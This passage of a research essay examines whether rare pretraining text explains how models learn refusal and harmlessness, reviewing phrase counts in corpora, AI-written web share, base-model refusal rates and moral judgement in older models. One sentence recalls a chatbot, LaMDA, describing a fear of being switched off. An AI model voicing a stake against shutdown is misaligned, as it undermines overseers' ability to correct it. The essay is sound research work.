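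Researchers can also use the correlation in reverse, to estimate what was in a corpus that a developer keeps secret. Merullo and colleagues used OLMo to fit a regression that predicts how often a term occurred in pretraining from how well the linear approximation works, then applied it to GPT-J without refitting it. In three of their examples, the estimated counts were 57,867 (true count 80,660), 68,523 (true count 36,055) and 575 (true count 1,603). All three are within a factor of three, but the workshop abstract describes the signal as "weak but significant" and the predictions as noisy.

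This method isn't ready to estimate how much text about refusals a commercial model learned from, though such an estimate would be very useful. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for later work because factual ones are much easier to count accurately. Their thresholds also don't transfer to harmlessness, because a map from countries to capitals is a different kind of object from a single direction that separates harmful from harmless text.

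### Changing the text and training again

Kandpal and colleagues tested for a causal effect by training two 4.8-billion-parameter models, one on C4, a 305-gigabyte web corpus, and the other on C4 with some documents removed. They sampled 100 trivia questions from each frequency band and removed every document that linked one of these questions to its answer. The model trained on the reduced corpus did much worse on questions that originally had many such documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

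This is good evidence that the documents mattered, but removing them cut the corpus by about 30% and took out everything else they contained. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made smaller changes to the training data. They used two OLMo 2 models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, whose training data, data order and early checkpoints are public, so they could return to a checkpoint, edit the next batch of documents and repeat that part of training. They focused on facts that the model had originally learned during that part.

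Replacing the documents in which a fact's subject and object co-occurred, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch, lowered accuracy on those facts. But accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would achieve. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object stopped the model from learning the facts at all, but required changing 17% to 44% of the batch. Moving documents with co-occurrences forward from the next batch made the model learn more of the facts early, though not all of them. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in any of these experiments.

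Co-occurrence is therefore one of several causes of learning. The model may also have learned part of a fact from earlier batches, which the researchers did not change, or by combining documents that each contain half of it. The experiments cover only short periods early in training, so we don't know how much of the effect would last until the end.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a control system that inserted paraphrases of a chosen piece of knowledge while a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model was training. Every 1,000 steps, the system adjusted the number of insertions based on a probe of how well the model knew the material. By the end of training, the model had learned it. This could be a better way to study rare norms than looking for a natural threshold, because researchers choose what the model should learn and record how much text it takes.

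### Counting strings and counting concepts

Even for facts, counting the relevant mentions is difficult. "Buffalo" can mean a city or its American football team, and an article about the team often calls it "the Bills" or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled about 400 million mentions of people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved using these labels were about the right entity. With string searches, that share fell as low as 27% as they retrieved more passages.

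A document may mention both the subject of a question and its answer and still be irrelevant to the question. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 documents that mentioned both, and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. The number of such documents still predicted accuracy, probably because documents that state a fact become more common along with those that only mention both names.

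Both methods need an entity to search for, and harmlessness isn't one. A search for "I can't help with that" would find some refusals, but also people quoting or mocking them. It would miss a pharmacist explaining on a forum why she won't recommend a dose, or the angry replies to a cruel joke, though either could teach a model something about harm. So any estimate of how common harmlessness is depends on how someone defines it and on the classifier or search engine that applies the definition.

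This also makes the cleanest causal experiments hard to copy for norms, because nobody can write a filter that removes a norm from a corpus by matching words, as can be done for a fact. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) removed every paragraph of an educational web corpus that contained all the words of a test fact's subject, relation and object. It then added the facts back at chosen frequencies and trained models from scratch, varying model size and the amount of text separately.

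Exam questions often have no pair of names to count, so Nadkarni and colleagues had to search for whole documents when they studied them. They compared BM25, which ranks documents by shared keywords, with Dense Passage Retriever, which compares numerical representations of meaning. For each question that a model had learned in a given stretch of training, they replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents and trained again. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48% with keyword search and to 59% with search by meaning. The baseline was 25%.

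Keyword search had a larger effect than search by meaning on all three question sets and for both models. This is discouraging for studies of harmlessness, where keywords help least. However, the search-by-meaning system was old, and a newer one might do better.

Influence functions use gradients to estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular output, so they don't need a search query. Nadkarni and colleagues note that earlier researchers found these methods sometimes no better than BM25 at finding relevant documents, and that the methods can give high scores to documents that don't express the fact in question. Such scores might be useful for studying a norm, since a model can learn kindness from a story that never states a rule. But it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects real influence or an error without removing the document and training the model again.

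### Context, variety and model size

The same number of examples can also teach a model different things, so raw counts can mislead. In the made-up arithmetic of Joshi and colleagues, for example, true answers taught a model to be truthful in general only when the same authors gave them consistently.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested how the frequency of a grammatical form affects a model's preference for it. English speakers say "explain the plan to me" but rarely "explain me the plan". According to one theory, learners conclude that the second form is wrong because they keep hearing the first where the second would have fitted. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on text that changed how often ten verbs appeared in each form. Tripling the conventional form strengthened the model's preference for it by 0.73 on the study's measure,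 while tripling the unconventional form weakened that preference by only 0.29.

If the effect depended only on frequency, the two changes should have been about equal in size. The model already had preferences from pretraining, so the difference may partly show that new text has more effect when it agrees with what a model has already learned. For a norm against helping with something dangerous, the useful examples might be texts in which someone could have helped but did something else, and counting refusals would miss many of those.

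*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) describes an experiment in which each word, entity and answer appeared the same number of times in each of eight artificial "eras", but the evidence for particular answers shifted between eras. For each of five random seeds, the team trained eight small models, one per era. The shifts raised the average TVS, a score that responds to changes over time in the evidence for an answer, from 0.23 to 0.35. An equal mixture of conflicting evidence in every era did not raise it.

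The same team counted how often short phrases ending in the correct answer appear in 25.7 billion tokens of OLMo's training data. A low count was the strongest predictor of the TVS score, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation. TVS measures something different from accuracy, so this doesn't contradict the large effects in trivia.

Variety probably matters too, but the evidence for this is thinner. Gottesman and colleagues found that models learned facts better from text that named the entities explicitly than from text that referred to them indirectly. A model may therefore learn less from a thousand passages that say "he" and "the city" than from a smaller number that give the names. Harm is often implicit in the same way, since news reports about poisonings seldom say that poisoning people is wrong.

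How many examples a model needs depends on its size. OLMo-7B needed fewer than half as many co-occurrences as OLMo-1B to represent a relation linearly. Small models can fail to learn even very common facts. On trivia questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest, which had 560 million parameters.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend among BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. I would not read this as a forecast, because the estimate varies model size but keeps the training recipe fixed.

 

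There is also evidence against that estimate. On questions about entities of varying popularity, Gottesman and colleagues report 10.4% accuracy for OLMo-1B and 13.9% for its similarly sized successor, OLMo-2-1B, so changes in training can also improve accuracy.

Most models in these studies are far smaller than current commercial ones, which probably need fewer examples to learn a rare concept. A gap between common and rare concepts in a one-billion-parameter model could therefore be much narrower in a large one. Models can also use rare information they cannot recall if it is in the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues added the relevant Wikipedia paragraph to the prompt, accuracy rose most on the rarest facts. A model might similarly follow a company's refusal policy well when the prompt includes it, even if the corpus barely does.

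Nearly all these experiments measure whether a model can recall something when asked. The hypothesis is about salience, and a model may know a concept without using it. One experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues comes closer to testing salience. They asked models which person the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The models did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession, although the question included no instruction to consider gender.

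The researchers then took training documents that mentioned professions with this bias, swapped the stereotypical pronouns for those of the other gender, and repeated a short part of training. The bias fell in both OLMo 2 models, for stereotypically male and female professions alike. Changing the text altered how readily the models used a concept without being asked to, as the first link of the hypothesis predicts. However, harmlessness has no equivalent of gendered pronouns that a program can find and swap.

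## How much assistant dialogue and refusal web text contains

Searching a corpus for specific phrases misses most of the text that could teach a model about harm. The method works better for testing a narrower part of the hypothesis, that the language of AI assistants, including their refusals, is rare and recent on the web. Assistants reuse the same phrases, so their text is easier to find than text that shows kindness or cruelty.

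### Before and after ChatGPT

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the web already had some text in which machines talk to people or decline to do things. Companies published scripts for customer-service agents, both human and automated. Fiction had talking computers such as HAL 9000, which refuses a user's request in *2001: A Space Odyssey* by saying "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", though it has no policy about which requests to decline. Researchers shared dialogue datasets. In June 2022 a Google engineer published conversations in which LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, described a fear of being switched off.

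ChatGPT's words then reached the web when people pasted its answers into blog posts and forums, or posted whole conversations on sites made for sharing them. The text in screenshots is mostly lost, because a corpus built from extracted text keeps only the caption or whatever people wrote about the picture. Chat logs can also enter a crawl as datasets. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that a dataset can end up in a crawl because its makers built it from web pages or because someone uploaded it afterwards, for instance to a code repository. People also began publishing pages that a model had written. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) found that machine-written articles increased on less popular news sites immediately after ChatGPT's release and were still increasing in May 2023.

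Whether a model learned from any of this text depends on the dates of its corpus. Most large corpora draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages built by a small non-profit since 2008. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024) quotes the archive's main crawl engineer as calling its share of the web "very, very small". The Pile dates from 2020. The first version of Meta's LLaMA used Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023). Dolma v1.7, an open corpus from 2024, does contain some assistant transcripts.

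Newer corpora still consist largely of old text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). FineWeb-2, the version for other languages, also uses 96 snapshots, which *EngGPT2* (2026) dates to between summer 2013 and April 2024. More than nine of those roughly eleven years came before ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, FineWeb also included pages from that year, as *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) notes, but it kept the older pages.

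### Counting phrases

Until recently, very few people could search a corpus this large. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced tools that count and search text across whole corpora. Infini-gram is an index that can count how often any exact string appears in trillions of tokens.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) uses infini-gram to count typical assistant phrases in the Pile (383 billion tokens) and Dolma v1.7 (2.6 trillion). It compares these counts with those from two much smaller post-training datasets, one of example dialogues (instruction data) and one of pairs of better and worse answers (preference data). The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

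| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Instruction data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "as an AI language model" doesn't occur in the Pile. It occurs 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the instruction data, which is about 4,000 times smaller than Dolma. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, at most one Dolma document in 3.5 million contains the phrase. The earlier calculation of how many bits a concept saves assumed that a rare norm appears in one document in 100,000, so this phrase is at least 35 times rarer. "I don't have time", which people say about themselves, is more common in the two web corpora than in the post-training data,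 so the difference isn't just that dialogues contain more sentences beginning with "I".

Text about chatbots is older, and its frequency changed less between the two corpora. Phrases such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded" occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma, or 0.36 and 0.54 times per billion tokens. Both corpora depict talking machines but contain almost no text in which the machine is the speaker.

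These counts support "rare and recent" quite strongly, but only for the assistant's way of describing itself. None of the phrases is a refusal of a harmful request. Refusals are harder to search for because assistants word them differently. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) compared how models from three families began their safe answers to 2,000 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 most often began with "I can't accommodate that request" (249 answers) or "I can't fulfill that request" (246). Mistral's most common opening was "It's important to note that" (192). A search for the Llama phrases would miss most of Mistral's refusals, and Mistral's phrase is so common in ordinary writing that searching for it would return mostly encyclopaedia entries and legal advice.

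Counting refusals separately in each crawl would show when they began to rise, but Common Crawl adds about 20 terabytes a month, which makes an exhaustive search infeasible. To find leaked test questions, the contamination report instead searched for their exact text with a web search engine, restricted the results to the years when a model's developers had collected their data, and then checked whether Common Crawl had stored those pages. The same method would work for refusals, though it would miss pages that have since disappeared or that the search engine never indexed.

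A classifier trained to recognise assistant dialogue could catch refusals in any wording. Its main problem is that such dialogue is rare. If one page in 100,000 contains assistant dialogue, and the classifier flags all of these pages but also 0.1% of the others, about 100 of every 101 flagged pages will be mistakes.

Classifiers can also learn the wrong cue. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) examined a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text and found that many of the machine-written examples still contained assistant boilerplate, such as an opening "Here is..." or a remark about being just a language model. A detector trained on these examples may learn to spot the boilerplate, and would then miss machine-written web pages from which it had been deleted.

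### How much of the web AI now writes

Researchers have better estimates for AI-written text in general. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contain text that AI wrote or edited, with 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

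Almost nobody published AI-written pages before 2022, so nearly everything a detector flags in snapshots from before then must be a mistake. The team used this to estimate how often each detector wrongly flags different kinds of page, used labelled test sets to estimate how often it misses AI-written pages, and corrected the later figures for both. Anyone who builds a classifier for assistant dialogue could calibrate it the same way.

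In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, much lower than the other study's 33%. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram, so most of the gap probably comes from how they counted. Pew reports the share of pages that the detector flagged, without correcting for those it missed. Its figure for .com pages from before ChatGPT was only about 1%, which suggests a fairly strict threshold.

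Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center notes in its account of the methods that Dolezal and colleagues, who used the Internet Archive, also arrived at 35% for newly published websites. Dolezal and colleagues' data end in mid-2025, a year before Bestvater and colleagues' data, so the share among new pages may have levelled off. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite that found the AI-written share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if the share among new pages has levelled off, the AI-written share of the whole web can keep growing for years as new pages accumulate.

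Most AI-written web text has little to do with refusals. It is most common on the least connected sites (27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites). Visokay and colleagues' examples of these sites include a French roofing contractor and a dog-walking service in Louisville. A model may well have written the roofing contractor's page, but the page won't contain a user asking for something dangerous and an assistant declining. It may still carry the assistant's style. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes, which AI models overuse, had roughly doubled on recently published pages since early 2023.

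That style did not necessarily come from the web. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found that words such as "delve" and "surpass" are far more frequent in abstracts written by ChatGPT than in scientific abstracts, news or Wikipedia, so high frequency in the pretraining corpus probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT overuses them. One suggestion is that the people who supplied feedback in post-training speak varieties of English in which "delve" is more common. An assistant can therefore have strong habits that word counts in its pretraining text would not predict.

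### Base models that refuse

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether base models refuse harmful requests and found that they do. This contradicts *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024), which states that base models do not refuse. If refusals were as rare in web text as the phrase "as an AI language model", we would expect base models to comply with harmful requests or continue them in some other way.

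One experiment gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the first LLaMA (7 billion). Each instruction was formatted as a user's message, followed by a marker for the assistant's reply. For LLaMA, the format consisted only of the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT". An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% of the harmful instructions and 3% of the harmless ones.

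LLaMA is the most interesting of the three models because all its web text predates ChatGPT and its other sources are unlikely to contain ChatGPT's refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful instructions. Some of these refusals could be due to incompetence, since an answer that begins "I'm sorry, I don't understand" would count as one. But a confused model should also refuse harmless instructions, and LLaMA refused at most about 9% of those, since the average across the three models was 3%.

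In a follow-up test reported in the discussion below the post, Pythia 12B, which was trained only on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a conversation with a helpful and polite AI assistant, although in many of its answers it said that it didn't understand or couldn't help. One commenter suggested that this happens because assistants in ordinary text refuse harmful instructions. Another agreed and added that a base model would predict less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman". If they are right, the refusals come from what people have written about human assistants. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output.

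LLaMA's refusals also differed in style. They were often short and blunt, while many from Qwen and Gemma, both trained after ChatGPT's release, read like a chat model's. Kissane and colleagues then looked for the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but did not work in LLaMA. Perhaps text from the ChatGPT era gives a model a more uniform way of refusing, which post-training then strengthens. But LLaMA is also a weaker model than Gemma 2, so the comparison can't establish whether training text explains the difference.

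Arditi and colleagues had also found this direction in base models, where it responds to harmful prompts much as it does in chat models. It might only represent harmfulness in base models, since Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal inside chat models. But when Kissane and colleagues added the refusal direction to the base models' activations, the models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, and also refused harmless ones. The link from the direction to refusing must therefore already exist after pretraining.

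The assistant's self-description behaves quite differently from refusal. Šekrst sampled 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, using prompts about consciousness, feelings and similar topics. Only 62 contained a first-person statement of being an AI, and inspection showed that all 62 were accidental. She expected a base model trained on Dolma to produce more of these statements, since Dolma contains assistant transcripts. But in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 74% of them came when the prompt asked for a story about a chatbot. The rate for plain questions was 0.8%, and it did not grow over trillions of tokens of training.

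Post-training on about 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue raised the share of all continuations with a first-person AI statement from 1.8% to 31%. The base model could already write a chatbot's part when a story called for it, but did not use that voice by default. This is close to the distinction between having a concept and finding it salient, and here the less salient behaviour also has very few examples in the corpus. However, the result comes from one small model, and Dolma v1.7 only approximates the text OLMo 2 was trained on.

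### Instruction data before post-training

Later base models sometimes refuse far more often. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, of 200 harmful requests, the base models of Qwen refused 97.5%, LLaMA 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. Growth in the number of refusals on the web is a doubtful explanation, because the rates differ widely even though the three models presumably learned from much the same web.

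The more likely explanation is that developers now put more than web text into pretraining. After Kissane and colleagues published their results, the researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 may not be base models in the traditional sense. According to its technical report, Qwen 1.5's successor, Qwen2, was pretrained partly on "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and text that earlier Qwen models generated. Google filtered unsafe utterances out of Gemma 2's corpus. Some researchers deliberately add safety material during pretraining, as in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026).

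A small amount of instruction data can add more stock assistant phrases to a pretraining mix than all of its web text. In Šekrst's instruction data, "as an AI language model" occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens. If similar data made up 1% of a pretraining mix and the rest never used the phrase, the phrase would occur about 27 times per billion tokens overall, more than 90 times as often as in Dolma. Developers often save such data for the last stage of pretraining, known as midtraining, where it may have a disproportionately large influence.

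If a developer filters out pages where someone asks for a dangerous recipe and gets it, pages where such a request is refused make up a larger share of what remains, even if nobody adds refusals. Chan initially suspected that this filtering mattered more for Gemma than leaked ChatGPT transcripts did. After seeing LLaMA's refusals, he concluded that ordinary training text must also contribute.

A refusal by a recent commercial base model is therefore weak evidence about the web. LLaMA and Pythia provide better evidence because their corpora predate ChatGPT, but both are old and rather weak models. Kissane and colleagues mention another possible case, the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. Its knowledge cutoff is September 2022, and a separate study by Qi and colleagues reported that it also refuses. A cleaner test would be to train one architecture twice, once on a crawl from before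 November 2022 and once on a crawl from after, with no instruction data in either.

### Corpora of 2025 and 2026

Assistant dialogue is probably still rare on the web itself. The phrase "as an AI language model" would have to be more than 90 times as common on the web as it was in Dolma to match the rate that 1% of instruction data would produce. The share of .com pages with AI-written or AI-edited text rose only about fourfold between early 2024 and August 2026, from 7.0% to 29.5%, and there is no reason to expect the phrase on most of those pages. This comparison is rough, because people also quote and discuss assistants far more than they used to, and newer assistants use other phrases.

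The premise is much less certain for the full training mix of a commercial model, because the developer may have added millions of dialogues in which an assistant declines requests, and outsiders usually can't tell. Finding that harmlessness is easy to bring out of a 2026 base model would therefore be weak evidence about the hypothesis, unless the developer has published the training data.

The assistant's stock phrases are recent, since they are absent or nearly absent from the Pile. But LLaMA refused about half of the harmful requests it was given, even though all its web text predates ChatGPT, so refusing such requests is not a recent behaviour.

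## Norms of harm and courtesy in older human text

LLaMA probably learned to refuse mostly from what people wrote to and about each other. The strongest objection to the hypothesis is that people have warned, scolded and advised each other in writing for centuries. If they label harm and rudeness on the web as thoroughly as they label sentiment, there is no reason to expect safety traits to lag behind capability traits.

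Advice columns are perhaps the clearest example of text that reveals norms. A reader describes how she treated her sister, and the columnist's answer shows whether she behaved badly, much as the end of a film review shows whether the critic liked the film.

| Kind of text | Implicit label | Behaviour it mostly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Advice columns, etiquette guides, forums that settle disputes | The verdict after an account of what someone did | Judging an act |
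| Forum rules and moderators' notices | The notice or angry reply after a comment | Disapproving of a speaker |
| Medical and legal warnings | The injury or penalty named next to an act | Judging an act dangerous or illegal |
| Professional codes | The duty attached to a role, such as a pharmacist's duty to ask for a prescription | Declining, stated as a rule |
| Fiction and moral argument | What happens to a character and how others talk about them | Judging people, and occasionally declining |

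Researchers have built large datasets from text like this. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations, each with a judgement of some action, such as that keeping things clean is good or that needing space from one's family is okay. *TrustGPT* (2023) reports a total of 292,000 norms. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), the situations came from the advice column *Dear Abby*, a collection of five-sentence stories, and two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they were in the wrong.

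The workers wrote the dataset's 292,000 judgements, so pretraining text doesn't supply them as labels. *Dear Abby* answers its readers, but a five-sentence story may not state a verdict. The dataset shows that people can find a norm in many kinds of ordinary situations. A model has to learn to do this from texts that state a verdict.

### Moral judgement before assistants

The early evidence that models learned to do this comes from old systems, which is useful because their training text could not have included an assistant's refusals. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to fill in missing words, mainly in English books and Wikipedia. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a direction in BERT's sentence vectors that separates right from wrong.

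They chose a set of good, neutral and bad verbs, such as "help" and "steal", and put each into questions like "Should I lie?". They then computed the direction along which the questions' vectors varied most, which accounted for about 26% of the variance. A phrase's position along this direction became its moral score, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

The scores correlated well with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students (0.78) and 234 crowdworkers (0.79). They also depended somewhat on context. For example, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4. Using the direction identified the more acceptable statement in 84% of 966 pairs from another dataset, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, without training on that dataset.

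Some of its mistakes were large. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as stealing, although the students were evenly split on it and the crowdworkers mostly approved. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1.

The choice of verbs mattered too. When Schramowski and colleagues started from random verbs, the main direction had at most a moderate correlation with people's answers. Morality was therefore not the main way verbs in general differed, and the researchers' selection worked as a kind of light supervision. The sentence vectors also came from a version of BERT trained further on pairs of sentences, so the results can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

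The 966 pairs came from ETHICS, a collection of over 130,000 examples for testing basic moral knowledge. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced the collection, describes the results of fine-tuned models at the time as "low but promising".

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, were more pessimistic about web text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, matched people's judgements on only 60.2% of their test questions. They concluded that models need explicit moral teaching, so they trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements, most of them from Social Chemistry. Delphi started from T5, a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters that already had extra training on common-sense questions. It got 92.8% of the test questions right and, for example, classed throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude.

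The team's own figures in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) suggest that pretraining had done more than this. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, which is higher than the 79.5% that GPT-4, a far stronger model from 2023, scored without them. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 2,000 judgements. GPT-3 probably scored low at first largely because it couldn't identify what kind of answer the test required.

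Training on the rest of the data added only about six percentage points. The annotators were mostly educated white Americans, and some of that gain may come from learning their views, which looks more like teaching than elicitation.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked moral concepts across 25 training checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters. He averaged the difference in activations between moral and neutral text for each of three datasets, including fables and ETHICS, to get a three-dimensional moral subspace. After 1,000 pretraining steps, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its final form, and by the end of pretraining the similarity was 0.999. Fine-tuning on demonstrations rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later post-training left it almost unchanged.

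A linear probe identified moral content with 100% accuracy at every OLMo-3 checkpoint. This is weaker evidence of moral judgement than the perfect score suggests, because recognising that a passage about a betrayal concerns morality is easier than deciding who was in the wrong. The result shows that the concept of morality forms before post-training, but OLMo-3 is recent enough to have been trained on plenty of text by AI assistants. BERT and GPT-3 are therefore better evidence that older human text is enough for the concept to form.

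### Judging, disapproving and declining

Suppose a man asks a forum how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing. A member who replies that spying on a partner is wrong is judging the act. One who calls him a creep is disapproving of the speaker, and one who knows how to do it but won't explain is declining the request. These behaviours often go together in people, but they can occur separately, as when an assistant lectures him on privacy and then gives him the instructions.

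BERT's moral direction and Delphi's answers are evidence of how models judge acts, but another experiment by Schramowski and colleagues suggests that this ability may have little effect on what a model writes. They gave GPT-2 toxic prompts and had it continue each one ten times. At least one continuation was toxic for 71% of the prompts. This fell to 31% when they used BERT's moral direction to veto candidate words. GPT-2's training text surely included a lot that condemned abuse, but the model still produced abuse when the prompt led toward it. However, the researchers did not look for a moral direction in GPT-2, so it may just have had a worse one than BERT.

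*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, argues that a system that generates moral judgements can't avoid reinforcing norms, even if its makers only intend to report what people think. That may well be true of the system's effect on readers, but it doesn't follow that the system will act on its own judgements.

The best evidence about disapproval comes from Reddit, which is divided into forums called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits over ten months. They trained a classifier for each subreddit to predict which comments its moderators would remove, then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment. If at least 96 classifiers predicted removal, the team treated the comment as a violation of a norm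 that holds across most of the site.

Annotators who read samples of these comments identified eight such norms. Most concern abuse, including personal attacks, misogynistic slurs, and racist or homophobic hate speech. Another 21 norms were shared by groups of subreddits, and 15 were each specific to one subreddit. This much norm enforcement supports the objection as far as courtesy is concerned.

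None of Reddit's eight site-wide norms is about helping someone do harm. The closest matches among the narrower norms are a ban on links to illegal sports streams and, on a science forum, the removal of diet advice and pro-anorexic content. Several of the narrower norms have little to do with harm. For example, moderators of some subreddits remove comments that only say thank you.

Older text on the web contains refusals, but probably far fewer than people actually make, because refusing often leaves no written trace. Professional codes set out what doctors and lawyers should turn down, and some characters in novels refuse to join in a crime. But a forum member who doesn't want to explain how to read someone else's messages can simply not reply, so the thread contains only answers from people willing to explain. A doctor usually refuses a request in a consulting room. The verdicts in advice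 columns, by contrast, are written for publication.

Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, at different points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token before the reply, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse them. Reblitz-Richardson compared the direction for refusing with the direction for giving a disapproving moral judgement, both measured just before the reply. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama 3.1, no higher than he would expect by chance. In Qwen2.5 it was 0.32, and the separation was less certain.

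### What reaches the corpus

Web crawlers rarely capture an offensive comment together with the reason for its removal, though such pairs would be an excellent source of implicit labels. When a moderator removes a Reddit comment, the site replaces its text with the word "removed". A crawler can therefore save the comment only before its removal, when the page doesn't yet show that a moderator objected to it.

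Chandrasekharan and colleagues had to record comments as people posted them and check a day later which had disappeared. Even then, they usually did not know why. Reddit's moderation bot posts reasons under the comments it removes, but some concern rules such as which websites an image may come from. Moderators often delete the replies to a removed comment as well, including any that object to it. The team found more than a million of these deleted replies.

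The comments that remain after moderation are a poor guide to what is acceptable, since moderators don't see everything. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) had to combine classifiers with crowdworkers to find violations at scale. About half of all subreddits have no written rules.

*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes a public dataset that labels over 40,000 removed comments with the norm each one broke. A model could learn from these labels if the files ended up in a crawl, but 40,000 comments are a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

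Filters then remove some of what the crawler collected. The makers of C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. When someone uses a slur in a thread, this removes the replies telling him off along with the slur. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that the discarded pages included some about medicine, health and law, where we would expect warnings. C4's makers also kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, so a stock warning that appears on thousands of pages may survive just once.

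Advice columns, etiquette guides and novels should get through these filters much more easily, because they tend to be long, original and polite. The objection is therefore strongest for judging acts, weaker for disapproval and weakest for declining. It is weaker for disapproval because the site or the filter often separates the rebuke from its cause.

### Refusal as a combination

Someone who accepts all this can still defend the objection by arguing that a model may not need many examples of refusals if it can build one from common concepts. People make requests everywhere on the web, harm is a familiar concept, and doctors, librarians and shop assistants all have roles with responsibilities. A model may predict that an assistant will refuse when a request, harm and a role with responsibilities appear together.

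Let *h*, *q* and *r* equal 1 when a text involves harm, a request, and a speaker with a responsible role, and 0 otherwise. The rule is then to refuse when

$$h + q + r > 2.5$$

A learner that already has the three concepts only has to find three weights and a threshold. In Awano and Suzuki's terms, pretraining has narrowed the possibilities to very few. The learner would use weak labels to combine concepts it already has rather than to learn a new one, and refusal could be easy to bring out even though it is rare in the corpus.

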